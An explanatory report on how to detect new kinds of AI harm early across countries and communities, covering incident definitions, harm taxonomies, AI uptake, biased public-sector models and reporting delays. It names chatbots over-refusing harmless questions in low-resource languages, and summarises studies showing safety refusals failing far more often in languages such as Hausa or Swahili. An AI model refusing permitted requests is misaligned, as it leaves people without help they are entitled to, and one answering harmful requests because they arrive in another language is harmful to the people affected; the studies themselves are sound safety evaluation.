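# How to identify new types of AI harm early in different countries and communities

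## What counts as a new type of AI harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write letters, screen job applicants and steer cars, and some of their actions injure people or cause them losses. Researchers and public bodies collect these cases and sort them into types, roughly as health authorities sort deaths by cause. A *harm type* is a class of injuries or losses that happen in the same way to the same kind of victim. Sorting works well for harms that somebody has already described, but badly for the first cases of a new type. Because companies in a few countries build systems that people use almost everywhere, those first cases may occur far from anyone who collects them.

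Psychological harm from chatbots is an example. Some people who talk to a chatbot for a long time end up distressed, or emotionally dependent on it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) rate how severe reported AI harms are, and an earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* had ten categories for the purpose, among them physical harm, property damage and financial loss. None was psychological. The current list, MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, has thirteen categories, and psychological harm is one of the additions. The number of people at risk is large. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, cite an estimate by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that about 0.07% of its weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. (That is a count of people who show the signs. How many of them the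 chatbot made ill is a separate and harder question.)

### The basic terms

If a fraudster phones a woman, uses voice-cloning software to pose as her grandson, and persuades her to send him money, she has suffered a *harm*. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) defines a harm as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests". Most databases also count damage to property and the environment. Because she was harmed, the call is an *AI incident*, which is an event that involves an AI system and in which someone or something is harmed.

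If a bank employee stops the transfer, the call is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases, uses a narrower category called "near harm". The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires that something outside the system prevented the injury. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this test, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because it has worked as designed. A *hazard* is broader than a near miss and covers any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Voice-cloning software that doesn't check whose voice goes into it is a hazard even before anyone uses it to make a call.

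The *developer* is the company that built the software. The *deployer* is whoever uses it on or for other people, here the fraudster, though more often an employer, a hospital or a government office. The *affected person* is anyone the system can harm, whether or not they use it. The woman on the phone, for example, never used it. Li and colleagues read 499 reported incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) and found that most of them harmed someone other than the user. An earlier analysis they cite, of 639 incidents across all kinds of AI, found the opposite. Both analyses rest on what people chose to report, and Li and colleagues warn that their own set is probably not representative.

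*Exposure* is the number of people, uses or decisions in which the harm could have occurred. In this case, it is everyone who received such a call. Ten victims among a thousand calls is a much higher rate of harm than ten among ten million. The last term, *setting*, means the language, institutions, social norms, law and economic conditions in which people use a system.

### Three senses of "new"

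People call a harm new when it comes about in a new way, reaches a new group, or grows so much that it becomes a different problem. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and much confusion comes from using evidence for one to support another.

Invented court cases are an example of a new way of causing harm. Lawyers have always misquoted precedents, but a chatbot can waste a hearing and leave a client badly served by a different route, composing a convincing judgment, complete with a case name and a quotation, that no court ever gave. Such filings have become frequent enough that Atherton and McGregor now give AI-generated legal errors their own section. To show that a way of causing harm is new, an investigator has to trace the chain from the system's output to the injury and then search earlier records for the same chain. One well-documented case can be enough, because the claim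 is about how the harm happens, not how often. Investigators usually test the AI's part in the chain with a counterfactual question: would this harm probably have occurred in much the same way without the system? The question is easy to answer for an invented citation but harder for a person whose mental health declined over months of conversation, and Gomez and colleagues found that it could not be answered from a single interaction.

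Sexual deepfakes, which are AI-made images that put a real person's face on a naked body, are a known harm that reached a new group when school pupils began making them of their classmates. Earlier victims were mostly famous women. The technique was already documented, so nobody needed to prove it again. The evidence still needs to show that members of the new group are being hurt, and that their injuries or their exposure differ from those of the groups already known. It also needs to rule out the possibility that the group had been suffering all along and nobody had asked.

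The same technology is also the basis for arguing that scale can create a new type of harm. At the peak of an episode involving Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, users generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, according to a count that Gomez and colleagues cite. A victim can report one image and a moderator can remove it, but that remedy stops working at thousands of images an hour, so the quantity changes the nature of the harm. Gomez and colleagues rate a single image at 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale and the whole pattern at 4 or 5. The higher rating is partly a judgement call, though. When they scored the episode against the scale's quantified descriptions, it reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the scale has no rule for combining scores across categories.

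A claim about scale therefore needs a rate over time, compared with exposure and an earlier baseline, and evidence of an effect that no single event would show. A large number alone is not enough, as Atherton and McGregor illustrate with service outages. Thousands of complaints that a chatbot is down establish that the failure was widespread, but not whether it harmed anyone.

The AI Incident Database has its own working test for repetition, which fits these three senses rather badly. Its editors may record an event as a *variant* of a known incident when the same system produces substantially similar harm through substantially similar causes. The criteria don't include who was harmed. By default, a familiar harm looks like another variant even when it reaches a new community or, as with deepfakes, has happened thousands of times. The guide lets editors open a separate record when merging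 would obscure distinct actors or locations, but someone has to notice that the difference matters.

### Three definitions of an incident

Whether an event is recorded depends on how an incident is defined, and the main collections use different definitions. The AI Incident Database records an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines an incident in *Name it to tame it* as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), an independent repository, defines it as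 "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and amounts to a crisis, a loss or something similar, whether the harm is actual or potential (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

| Does it admit… | AI Incident Database | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| near misses? | Yes, if something outside the system prevented the harm | No; a near miss is a hazard | Yes, through "potentially causes harm" |
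| gradual harm? | Only where it breaks down into identifiable events or decisions | The wording allows it ("circumstance or series of events") | The wording excludes it ("sudden") |
| harm to groups? | Yes, including institutions and social systems | Yes ("groups of people", "communities") | The definition names no victim; AIAAIC's list of harms includes communities and societies |

The interrupted phone call is an incident under the AI Incident Database's definition but a hazard under the OECD's, because nobody lost any money. AIAAIC would count it if the story became public.

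Gradual harm sorts the other way. Suppose a study finds that a pricing system has charged one ethnic group more than others for years, and that the researchers have only the statistics, with no individual transactions to point to. On a plain reading of the OECD's wording this could be an incident, a circumstance that leads to a violation of rights. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat such a finding as an "issue", the database's term for a harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet tied to an event, until someone can identify the underlying cases. Under AIAAIC's definition the trouble is that nothing about it was sudden. (AIAAIC's repository also holds issues alongside incidents, so the finding might still get in by another door.)

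Gomez and colleagues call the hardest cases of this kind *standing conditions*, which are ongoing, low-severity harms across a large population, with no clear start, end or single event to isolate. Their main example is psychological harm from chatbots. An archive of events will tend to miss such harms, however diligent its editors are. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results, which draw on 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC.

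*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A year later, Sidhu and colleagues still listed as open questions whether anyone should standardise the term and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Laws add narrower definitions of serious incidents. Wider definitions seem better for finding new harms, because a near miss can reveal how a harm would come about before anyone is hurt. They also bring in more noise, but this is tolerable as long as each record makes clear whether the harm happened, nearly happened or is only feared.

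### What a list of harm types does

A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for sorting cases into them. Its main use is to make counts comparable. OpenAI reports users with risk factors for psychosis or mania. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, looked for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations and found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000. As Gomez and colleagues point out, the two companies are measuring overlapping but different things, so nobody can add or compare their figures.

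MIT's categories grew out of the AI Harm Framework of CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which helps users build their own lists of harms. Users first check for four elements set out by the AI Incident Database: an entity, a harm it experienced, a direct link from that harm to a system's behaviour, and an AI system. They then decide whether the harm is tangible (observable and verifiable, such as a broken leg or an emptied account) or intangible, and whether it has occurred or only may occur. Finally, they assign a category. CSET supplies some common ones, including physical health or safety, financial loss, property damage, "detrimental content", differential treatment and violations of privacy or civil rights, and lets users add more. CSET also observes, correctly, that data on tangible harm are more consistent and less noisy, which tempts researchers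 to focus on injuries and financial losses.

MIT's tracker uses ten harm categories from CSET's work and adds three: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates the harm in every category from negligible to catastrophic.

Before those additions, the list could lead people to miss a case in two ways, neither of which would show up in the totals. First, a harm with no column gets no score, so it cannot cross any threshold that would prompt someone to look at it. Gomez and colleagues found this with distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity, none of which matched the severity descriptions they were using. Second, a case can be filed under the nearest heading. Someone using only CSET's common categories would probably have filed a sexual image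 of a child under detrimental content or a violation of rights, along with many other kinds of harm.

Other lists already included psychological harm. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) compares nine taxonomies, including its own for AIAAIC, and only CSET's has no psychological category. Li and colleagues merged earlier lists, tested the result on their incidents and ended with 41 harms, of which only one, "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from the literature they had reviewed. So a harm that looks unprecedented in one list is worth looking for in several others. The one-in-41 figure is only limited evidence that existing lists cover most harms, however, because it comes from archives that rarely include gradual ones.

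Comparing AI harms over time requires fixed categories, although Abercrombie and colleagues come close to saying that lists should change whenever something new turns up. They argue that stability suits the naming of plants and animals, while emerging technology requires flexibility. But if a list adds a category for psychological harm this year, a jump in recorded psychological harm this year doesn't show that such harm has increased. Sidhu and colleagues count this among the field's unsolved problems. Gomez and colleagues offer the precedent of banking regulation, where supervisors could monitor losses against a tolerable level only after institutions had agreed on the types of loss and reported them consistently.

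Both sides can have most of what they want if someone reclassifies the old records whenever the list of categories changes. This used to take months of reading, but language models have made it much faster. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes applying MIT's categories across the archive, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the OECD is re-annotating older cases in its own collection with its current method. But a model can only find what the original report mentions. A journalist who wrote about a chatbot before anyone worried about dependence may have left out the user's state of mind, so counts for the years before a category existed are likely to be too low. Adding a category also doesn't capture harms that build up across many events. MIT says its scale misses diffuse harms, such as the displacement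 of workers, because it rates incidents one at a time.

### How far AI use has spread

In the first quarter of 2026, 17.8% of the world's working-age population used a generative AI product, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 31.3% in the United States and, according to IT-Online, 23.1% in South Africa. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* reports 27.5% in the Global North (broadly the richer countries) and 15.4% in the Global South. Half a year earlier, the figures were 24.7% and 14.1%, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026). The gap therefore widened from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points.

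A little over two-thirds of AI users live in the South, even though only 15.4% of working-age people there use AI, compared with 27.5% in the North. This follows from the world average of 17.8%, which is possible only if about four-fifths of working-age people live in the South. The figures therefore suggest that AI harm is not mainly a rich-country problem.

Microsoft derives its estimates from data on its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access, so its exact figures should be treated with some caution. But the general pattern also appears in a Google study, reported by 邱 (2026) in *AI也有貧富差距？*, in which AI use per person closely tracks national income per person. Language also matters. In countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak low-resource languages (those with little digital text, for which developers train and test AI systems less well),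 Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use even after adjusting for income and internet access. Bika (2026), in *2bn still offline as AI era takes off*, reports that about 2 billion people are still offline.

All the usage figures count only users, so they leave out people affected by someone else's use of AI, such as a woman who answers a call from a cloned voice or a farmer without internet access whose loan application a bank's model rejected.

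## How the same AI system causes different harms in different settings

A company that sells a chatbot in fifty countries usually sends nearly the same software to all of them, but the harms can differ because local conditions differ. The system may work badly in the local language, or its developers may have had no data on the people it assesses. Officials may treat its mistakes as final, neighbours may punish someone for what it produced, and a poor family may have no savings to cover a loss. These causes often occur together, but each leaves different evidence, so it helps to examine them separately.

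### Language

Developers use mostly English examples to train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and rely on that training carrying over to other languages. Often it carries over only in part, so a chatbot may understand a dangerous request in Swahili well enough to answer it, but not refuse it as it would in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined several models in which refusing a harmful request goes with a recognisable pattern of internal activity. In Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, harmful requests mostly produced less than 10% of the pattern found in English, although the models did seem to register what the requests were about.

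*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach, in which a widely used model's safeguards failed on fewer than 1% of unsafe requests in English and 79% in low-resource languages. Later tests show a smaller gap between languages. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) put 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, in English and five other languages.

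| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% |
| Tagalog | 5 | 6.7% |
| Hindi | 7 | 9.3% |
| Yoruba | 7 | 9.3% |
| Bengali | 8 | 10.7% |
| Swahili | 8 | 10.7% |

The difference between English and the other five together is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0013), but the sample is too small to distinguish the five from one another. One program translated the requests and another judged the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. Models also aren't always safer in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages, and 22 of them were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages.

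In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models 500 prompts in each of twelve South Asian languages, on subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics. For the same model and the same prompt, all twelve answers received the same safety label only 12.8% of the time. This figure can make the models look more inconsistent than they are, because one differing label counts as a mismatch. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of getting the usual label, all twelve would match only about 12% of the time. Some of the mismatches are also probably labelling errors, since the labels came from another language model that agreed with human annotators only fairly well. Some models also refused harmless questions, a failure that few people would think to report. The worst, an old and small Mistral model, refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi.

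For most users, a wrong answer to an innocent question is a bigger danger than a failure to refuse a harmful one. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, and two bilingual medical experts checked every translation. On average, the models were 15.4 percentage points less accurate in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points less accurate in Zulu. The five commercial models were only 1.9 to 5.5 points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu as a group than in the well-resourced languages. For three models built specially for medicine, that gap was 13.6 to 20.8 points.

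Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, found the same split in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. They asked six models matching questions in English and Hausa about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, and two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigeria's treatment guidelines. The five models small enough to run offline on an ordinary computer gave harmful answers in 5% of English cases and 38% of Hausa cases. The sixth, a leading commercial model, gave none in either language. The 38% figure is uncertain since the raters often disagreed about harm, mainly because one of them counted a garbled reply to an emergency as harmful and the other didn't. When garbled replies were counted as harmful only in emergencies, the figure fell to 25%. The study covered only 128 answers, but the gap between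 the small models and the commercial one is too wide for the raters' disagreement to explain.

The language gap increasingly depends on which model people use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports 94.0% average accuracy for Claude Fable 5.1 on a knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. That average can hide a poor score in one language, and the test doesn't measure safety. Still, an investigator should start by finding out which model people in a place use, because a good result for the best model is little evidence about the free one that a clinic runs offline.

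### People missing from the training data

When a deployer applies a model to a different group of people from the one in its training records, the model still produces scores with the same apparent confidence, but its errors are concentrated in the new group. Testing often misses these errors because developers tend to take the test records from the same source as the training records.

Medicine had this problem before AI did. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, mostly on light-skinned people. In a 2020 study that Gaikwad cites, Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device read as normal. Other researchers had documented the effect in 2005, but their work did not lead to a fix.

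A child-welfare system in Latin America scores 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information about their parents, although its developers deliberately excluded both groups from training and testing. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe how their organisation, Eticas, audited it in 2019 and 2020. The system scores 3.9 million children and produces monthly lists of which children local offices should look at first.

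Migrant children are a less obvious case. Many have no national identity number, so they are probably underrepresented in the official records. The model predicted high risk for citizens 1.62 times as often as for foreign children. Someone reading that figure alone might conclude that the foreign children were safer, but the auditors thought the opposite more plausible. (The institutions that commissioned the audit never released it, and Eticas names neither them nor the country, so outsiders can't check these findings.)

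Eticas published an audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns staff in Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to deteriorate. By 2021, the system had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. The auditors analysed 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the system's alerts about men were correct, compared with 39.3% of those about women. The system also missed too many of the younger women who were in danger. The ratio comparing missed cases between groups was 1.43 for these women, above the auditors' limit of 1.25.

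Missing data may be only part of the explanation. The system's developers trained it to predict deaths in hospital, and fewer women than men in the sample died (12.3% against 17.4%). When an event is rarer in one group, a larger share of that group's alerts will be false even if the model is equally good for both groups. This could explain some of the false alarms, but not the missed cases. Whatever the cause, the auditors' advice to warn staff that the system underestimates risk for younger women was sensible and easy to carry out.

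Failures of this kind are easier to catch when people can see the right answer for themselves. Tanzania's government wanted to use AI to decide which roads to repair, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation in Washington. The existing algorithms had been trained on smooth roads in the United States and Europe, while more than 95% of Tanzania's roads are partly paved dirt. The algorithms did not work well enough, so the government worked with researchers to label local images and train a new one. Anyone who looks at a road can see that the software has misjudged it, whereas a caseworker can't tell a child's correct risk score by looking at the child.

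### Institutions that make an error final

Most mistakes do limited damage if someone corrects them quickly. To get a mistake corrected, a person has to learn that a decision was made, find out what it was based on, and reach someone with the power to change it. They also have to get by in the meantime. If any of these steps is impossible, the mistake goes uncorrected.

The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to work out which records in different government databases belong to the same person. Software of this kind can merge the records of two people with similar names. One of them may then appear to own the other's car, and so look too well off for a food subsidy. The applicant can't see the merged record, and the official at the counter may not see it either. Outsiders don't know how often this happens in Telangana. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, Amnesty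 International tried to audit the system but could not get access. In 2024 it published its methodology and human rights findings instead.

Buenos Aires had a different problem, because the system caused harm even when the software made no mistakes. The law allowed the city to use face recognition only to look for people on a list of fugitives. Two civil-society organisations, ODIA and CELS, challenged the system in court, and in 2022 court-ordered technical examinations documented searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. The court ruled that the system was unconstitutional. People can't appeal against searches they don't know about, and testing the software's accuracy would not have revealed these searches.

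Complaints are also harder to resolve when the people responsible for an AI system are far away. Someone in a poorer country who complains to a large technology company usually reaches a regional office. According to the Carnegie Endowment, these offices mostly handle sales and operations, while the staff responsible for AI policy work at headquarters, often in the United States. Governments can face the same problem. An academic centre on another continent helped to develop the child-welfare model, and when the developers, data and affected families are in different countries, each party can say that someone else is responsible.

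These cases show that errors and abuses can go uncorrected for years, but not how much more often this happens in poor countries than in rich ones. Finding that out would require comparing how many people appeal in each place, how long they wait and how many succeed.

### Social norms

The same fake sexual image, made with the same software, can do different amounts of harm, depending partly on what other people do when they see it. It may cause a painful week in one family, while in another a woman may lose her engagement, her job or her physical safety, even if everyone accepts that the picture is fake.

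Sexualised images that users made with Grok in early 2026 caused alarm in many countries at once. In January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X, the platform where Grok operates. It cited "deeply concerning reports" of undressed images of people and sexualised images of children, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. X responded by warning that users who made illegal content would face consequences. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok the same month.

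The British response was slower. In June, Grok was still hosting sexualised fakes of famous women, months after its developer xAI had promised to act, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against such images. In October, it was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

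The fact that some countries blocked the service is poor evidence that the images did more damage there. Governments' responses also reflect their legal powers, how readily they block websites, and how much they worry about free speech. Surveys of victims are a better source on how the images harmed the women in them.

Caste bias has been easier to measure, at least in the models' outputs. Caste is a social hierarchy that in India can affect whom people marry, where they live and what work they get. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) gave models questions without enough information to answer them, and hinted at a person's group through typical characteristics instead of naming it. An unbiased model would score about zero. Across the open-weight models (which anyone can download), the average score for caste was 0.60, the highest for any kind of bias tested. Two small commercial models showed less bias,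 with Claude 4.5 Haiku scoring 0.23 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 0.15. When questions with these hints did contain the answer, scores fell to between 0.03 and 0.14. This suggests that the risk is greatest where a system has to judge people on little information, such as when an employer uses one to sort short job applications.

Similarly, *AMBEDKAR* (2025) found that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, favoured dominant castes such as Brahmin and Bania and underrepresented marginalised groups such as Valmiki and Chamar. In Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's tests, a question about whether Brahmins are superior was labelled "unsafe" in English and Hindi, but "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. None of these studies traced an output to a person it harmed, so they measure a hazard rather than actual harm. But even a thorough bias test would miss this hazard if it covered only race and gender.

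### Economic position

Poor families tend to deal with the state more than rich ones do. They apply for benefits and rely on public clinics, and each contact leaves a record. A model trained on those records has a lot of data on poor families and very little on others. If it is used to predict which families need attention, it can rate families as higher risk because they are poor.

The child-welfare system described above is the clearest measured case. Its designers wanted to find children whose rights were at risk, but nobody records that directly, so they needed something else to predict. They considered five candidates and chose entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family, because the model could predict it best. But officials decide on these separations, and only for families they know about. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, many children suffer serious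 violations without ever entering such a programme. The model therefore learned to find children who resemble past cases.

The system predicted higher risk for children whose parents had less education and for those in poorer municipalities. When the government announced the system, Eticas warned publicly that it would work as a detector of poverty, and its auditors later concluded that it did. A child with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency was almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. Some of that may reflect real danger, since problems can run in families, but it also means that once a family has come to the agency's attention, it tends to stay there. The developers left indigenous status out of the model, presumably to avoid discrimination, but indigenous children still received higher predictions (1.0 against 0.78 on the auditors' measure),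 and the omission made that difference harder to monitor.

The model's official performance score does not show how many mistakes it makes. The developers reported a score of 0.94, which means that, given a random child who was later separated from their family and a random child who was not, the model ranks the first higher 94% of the time. About 3 children in 1,000 are separated, and the system flags the 5% with the highest scores. Among 1,000 typical children, it would flag 50. At its measured detection rate of 73%, those 50 would include about two of the three children who are later separated. The other 48 or so would not be separated. Whether being flagged hurts them depends on what the local office does next, since a visit to offer help is very different from the start of an investigation.

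Money also affects how much damage a mistake does. An office worker wrongly rejected by one bank's model can try another bank, but a farmer who can borrow only through a single lending app may miss the planting season if the app wrongly rejects him. Investigators can't detect this difference from the error rate alone if it is the same for both.

Researchers can measure who is harmed. India guarantees rural households paid work, and the research group LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments under that scheme. The payments relied on Aadhaar, the national identity number, and the group compared delays and rejections by caste. The payment system may not count as AI, but the same method would work for an AI system that decides on loans or benefits, if someone releases the records.

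### Are the harms different, or only more frequent?

Even if all of these cases are accurate, AI harms could still be basically the same everywhere and vary only in frequency. A list of harms from one well-monitored country would then be enough for the rest of the world, and the remaining work would be to count them. But if the kinds of harm also vary, some will go unnoticed until someone who knows the setting describes them.

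The best evidence for this view comes from real conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and used a language model to rate the safety of the answers in 15,555 conversations about health. The share of high-risk conversations was 20.6% in Nigeria, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan. In all four countries, questions about managing a medical condition were the riskiest of the common types, and general health questions were much safer. The model then re-rated some of the conversations using what the user had told ChatGPT earlier. About a quarter of those first rated safe were now rated risky for that particular user, and this share was almost identical in the four countries.

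This is impressive agreement across very different places, but it has limits. There was no rich country in the comparison. The volunteers came from an online work platform, so they were probably more used to technology than their neighbours, and perhaps more like each other than their countries are. The ratings measure risk, not what happened to anyone. Some differences also appeared beneath the similar totals. In Nigeria, 27.7% of women's conversations were high-risk against 10.0% of men's, a gap that the other three countries didn't show. A missing referral to a doctor was a problem in 61.3% of the high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read closely in India, but only 19.4% in Nigeria. (These last figures rest on about 30 conversations per country, so they may not hold up.)

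Many of the harms in this section are not limited to one setting. Wrong medical answers in Hausa are mostly the same ones a model can give in English, but they are far more common. Robot Laura's missed warnings could happen in any hospital, and the pulse oximeter harmed patients in rich countries. The Carnegie Endowment argues that many AI harms in poorer countries also affect marginalised communities in Europe and North America, because the harms depend on who has power rather than on where people live. That seems right, and it means a country is often too large a unit for this work, since a migrant neighbourhood in a rich city may have more in common with a town abroad than with the next district.

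Other cases fit less well. In Buenos Aires, the wrong was breaking a particular legal limit, so an investigator would have to know the local law to recognise it. Migrant children without identity numbers were at a disadvantage because of how one country keeps its records. Even in the language tests, one of the small models answered some Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language from another part of Africa. Testing in English would not reveal that failure. The Grok images fall in between, because the act was the same everywhere but the consequences for the victims probably differed.

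Much of the disagreement is about how broad the categories are. If "discrimination" counts as a single type of harm, then caste bias is not a new type, and the view that harms are universal is true almost by definition. But testers have to write specific questions, and to test for caste bias they need to know which surnames, jobs and customs people associate with which group. A general list of harms is a useful starting point because it covers most of the ways a system can fail, but investigators can't work out from the list alone what a particular failure will do to someone in a particular place.

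### Questions to answer before a system enters a new setting

Suppose a company runs a health chatbot in Lagos, where people write to it in English on their own phones, and now wants to offer it in a rural, Hausa-speaking district in northern Nigeria. Family members there often share one phone. The connection is also poor, so the company plans to use a smaller model that works offline. The questions in the table apply to most systems, not only this hypothetical one, and a team that includes people who live in the new setting can go through them in a day or two.

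| Question | In Lagos | In the rural district |
|---|---|---|
| Which model will people use, and in which language? | A large model, in English | A small offline model, in Hausa. Test exactly this combination. |
| Who can judge whether an answer is right? | Doctors who know the national guidelines | Health workers who know the guidelines, speak Hausa and know the local remedies |
| Which people did the developers have no data on? | Probably few of the users | Older people, and people who can't read and ask someone else to type |
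| Whom can it hurt besides the user? | Mainly the users' children | Anyone in the household or village on whose behalf someone asks |
| Who else can see the conversation? | Usually nobody | Anyone who picks up the phone |
| What happens if they do? | Usually embarrassment | Possibly violence, or losing access to the phone. Ask midwives and women's groups in private. |
| Who would notice a wrong answer, and how soon? | A pharmacist or doctor, within days | Perhaps nobody, if the clinic is hours away |
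| How can someone complain? | Through a form in the app | In person at the clinic, in Hausa, without needing the phone |
| What else could someone do with the records? | The company could use them for advertising | A relative could use them to control someone. Store as little as possible. |
| What result would stop the launch, and who decides? | The medical director, on a test in English | A doctor from the district, on a test in Hausa |

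Shared phones create the hardest problem, because safety and privacy conflict. The findings of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that a chatbot gives safer advice if it considers what it already knows about a person, such as an ulcer or a recent operation. On a shared phone, a stored history would expose one person's questions to everyone else who uses it. It would also mix up several people's illnesses, so the chatbot might warn a woman about her husband's medicine and overlook her pregnancy. The company would do better to store nothing and begin each conversation with a few short questions: who the advice is for, how old they are, whether they could be pregnant, and what illnesses and medicines they have. The first question matters especially for women, because in Nigeria about 11% of the health conversations women had in the study concerned a dependant, compared with 1% of men's.

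Privacy also affects what people are willing to ask. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) tested a chatbot in Nepali and found only 0.32% of the answers unsafe, but noted that users who didn't trust the system to keep them anonymous may have held back their real questions. In a district where people share phones, a low rate of unsafe answers could mean that the chatbot is safe, or that the people with the riskiest questions aren't using it. The district's midwives and women's groups are more likely to know which explanation is right.

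The usual advice to see a doctor also needs rewriting. It is a sensible precaution in Lagos, but where the clinic is hours away, people will ignore a chatbot that gives this advice about every cough, and may then ignore it when a child with malaria can no longer drink. The local version should list the signs that mean someone must travel that night and explain what to do on the way.

The test in Hausa should use questions that local people have written or at least checked. Gabriel and colleagues mistakenly used a Yoruba word for a herbal remedy in their Hausa questions, and it confused the models. The test also has to be large enough. If the company asks 12 questions and gets no harmful answers, that proves very little, because a model that answers harmfully 20% of the time would still pass about once in 15 attempts. If it asks 300 varied questions and gets none, the true rate for questions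 of that kind is probably below 1%.

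## Why harms are noticed late, and how to find where the delay arises

Testing a chatbot before launch catches only the failures that somebody thought to test for. Others become known through the people they hurt, sometimes years later. The *detection delay* is the time from the first harmful event to when someone able to act recognises a pattern. To shorten it, an investigator first has to find out where the delay arises, because the remedy depends on the cause. A complaints form in Hausa won't help if people don't know that software rejected them, or if a ministry already has the complaints and ignores them.

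### The steps between a harm and its recognition

Suppose a lending app wrongly rejects a farmer. Before anyone fixes the app, the farmer has to realise that the rejection was a mistake, suspect the software rather than bad luck, find out where to complain, and do so. A clerk then has to record the complaint, someone has to notice that other farmers have the same problem, and a person with power over the app has to accept the finding.

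| Step | What causes delay | A sign that the delay is here |
|---|---|---|
| The event occurs | The injury follows months after the use, or builds up slowly | Harm appears mainly among people who started using the system long ago |
| The person recognises harm | They never see the decision, or think the result is normal | Interviewers find losses that people had not thought of as harm |
| They link it to AI | Nobody told them that software was involved | Complaints describe the result ("my loan fell through") but no system |
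| They know where to report | No office is responsible, or it works in another language | People tell friends or a local radio station, but no authority |
| They report | They fear punishment or shame, or expect nothing to change | Reports jump when a trusted group offers to file them |
| Someone records it | Staff deal with the caller and write nothing down | Front-line staff can describe many cases that the files lack |
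| Someone sees a pattern | Each office holds a few cases and thinks they are isolated | Similar cases turn up in several offices that don't share records |
| Someone with power accepts it | Accepting it costs money or means admitting fault | Internal warnings are older than the official denials |

Some cases are lost at each step between a harm and a report, and the losses multiply, so few cases may be reported even if no single step loses most of them. If half of the people harmed recognise the harm, half of those link it to the system, half of those know where to report it and half of those do so, only about 6% of cases produce a report.

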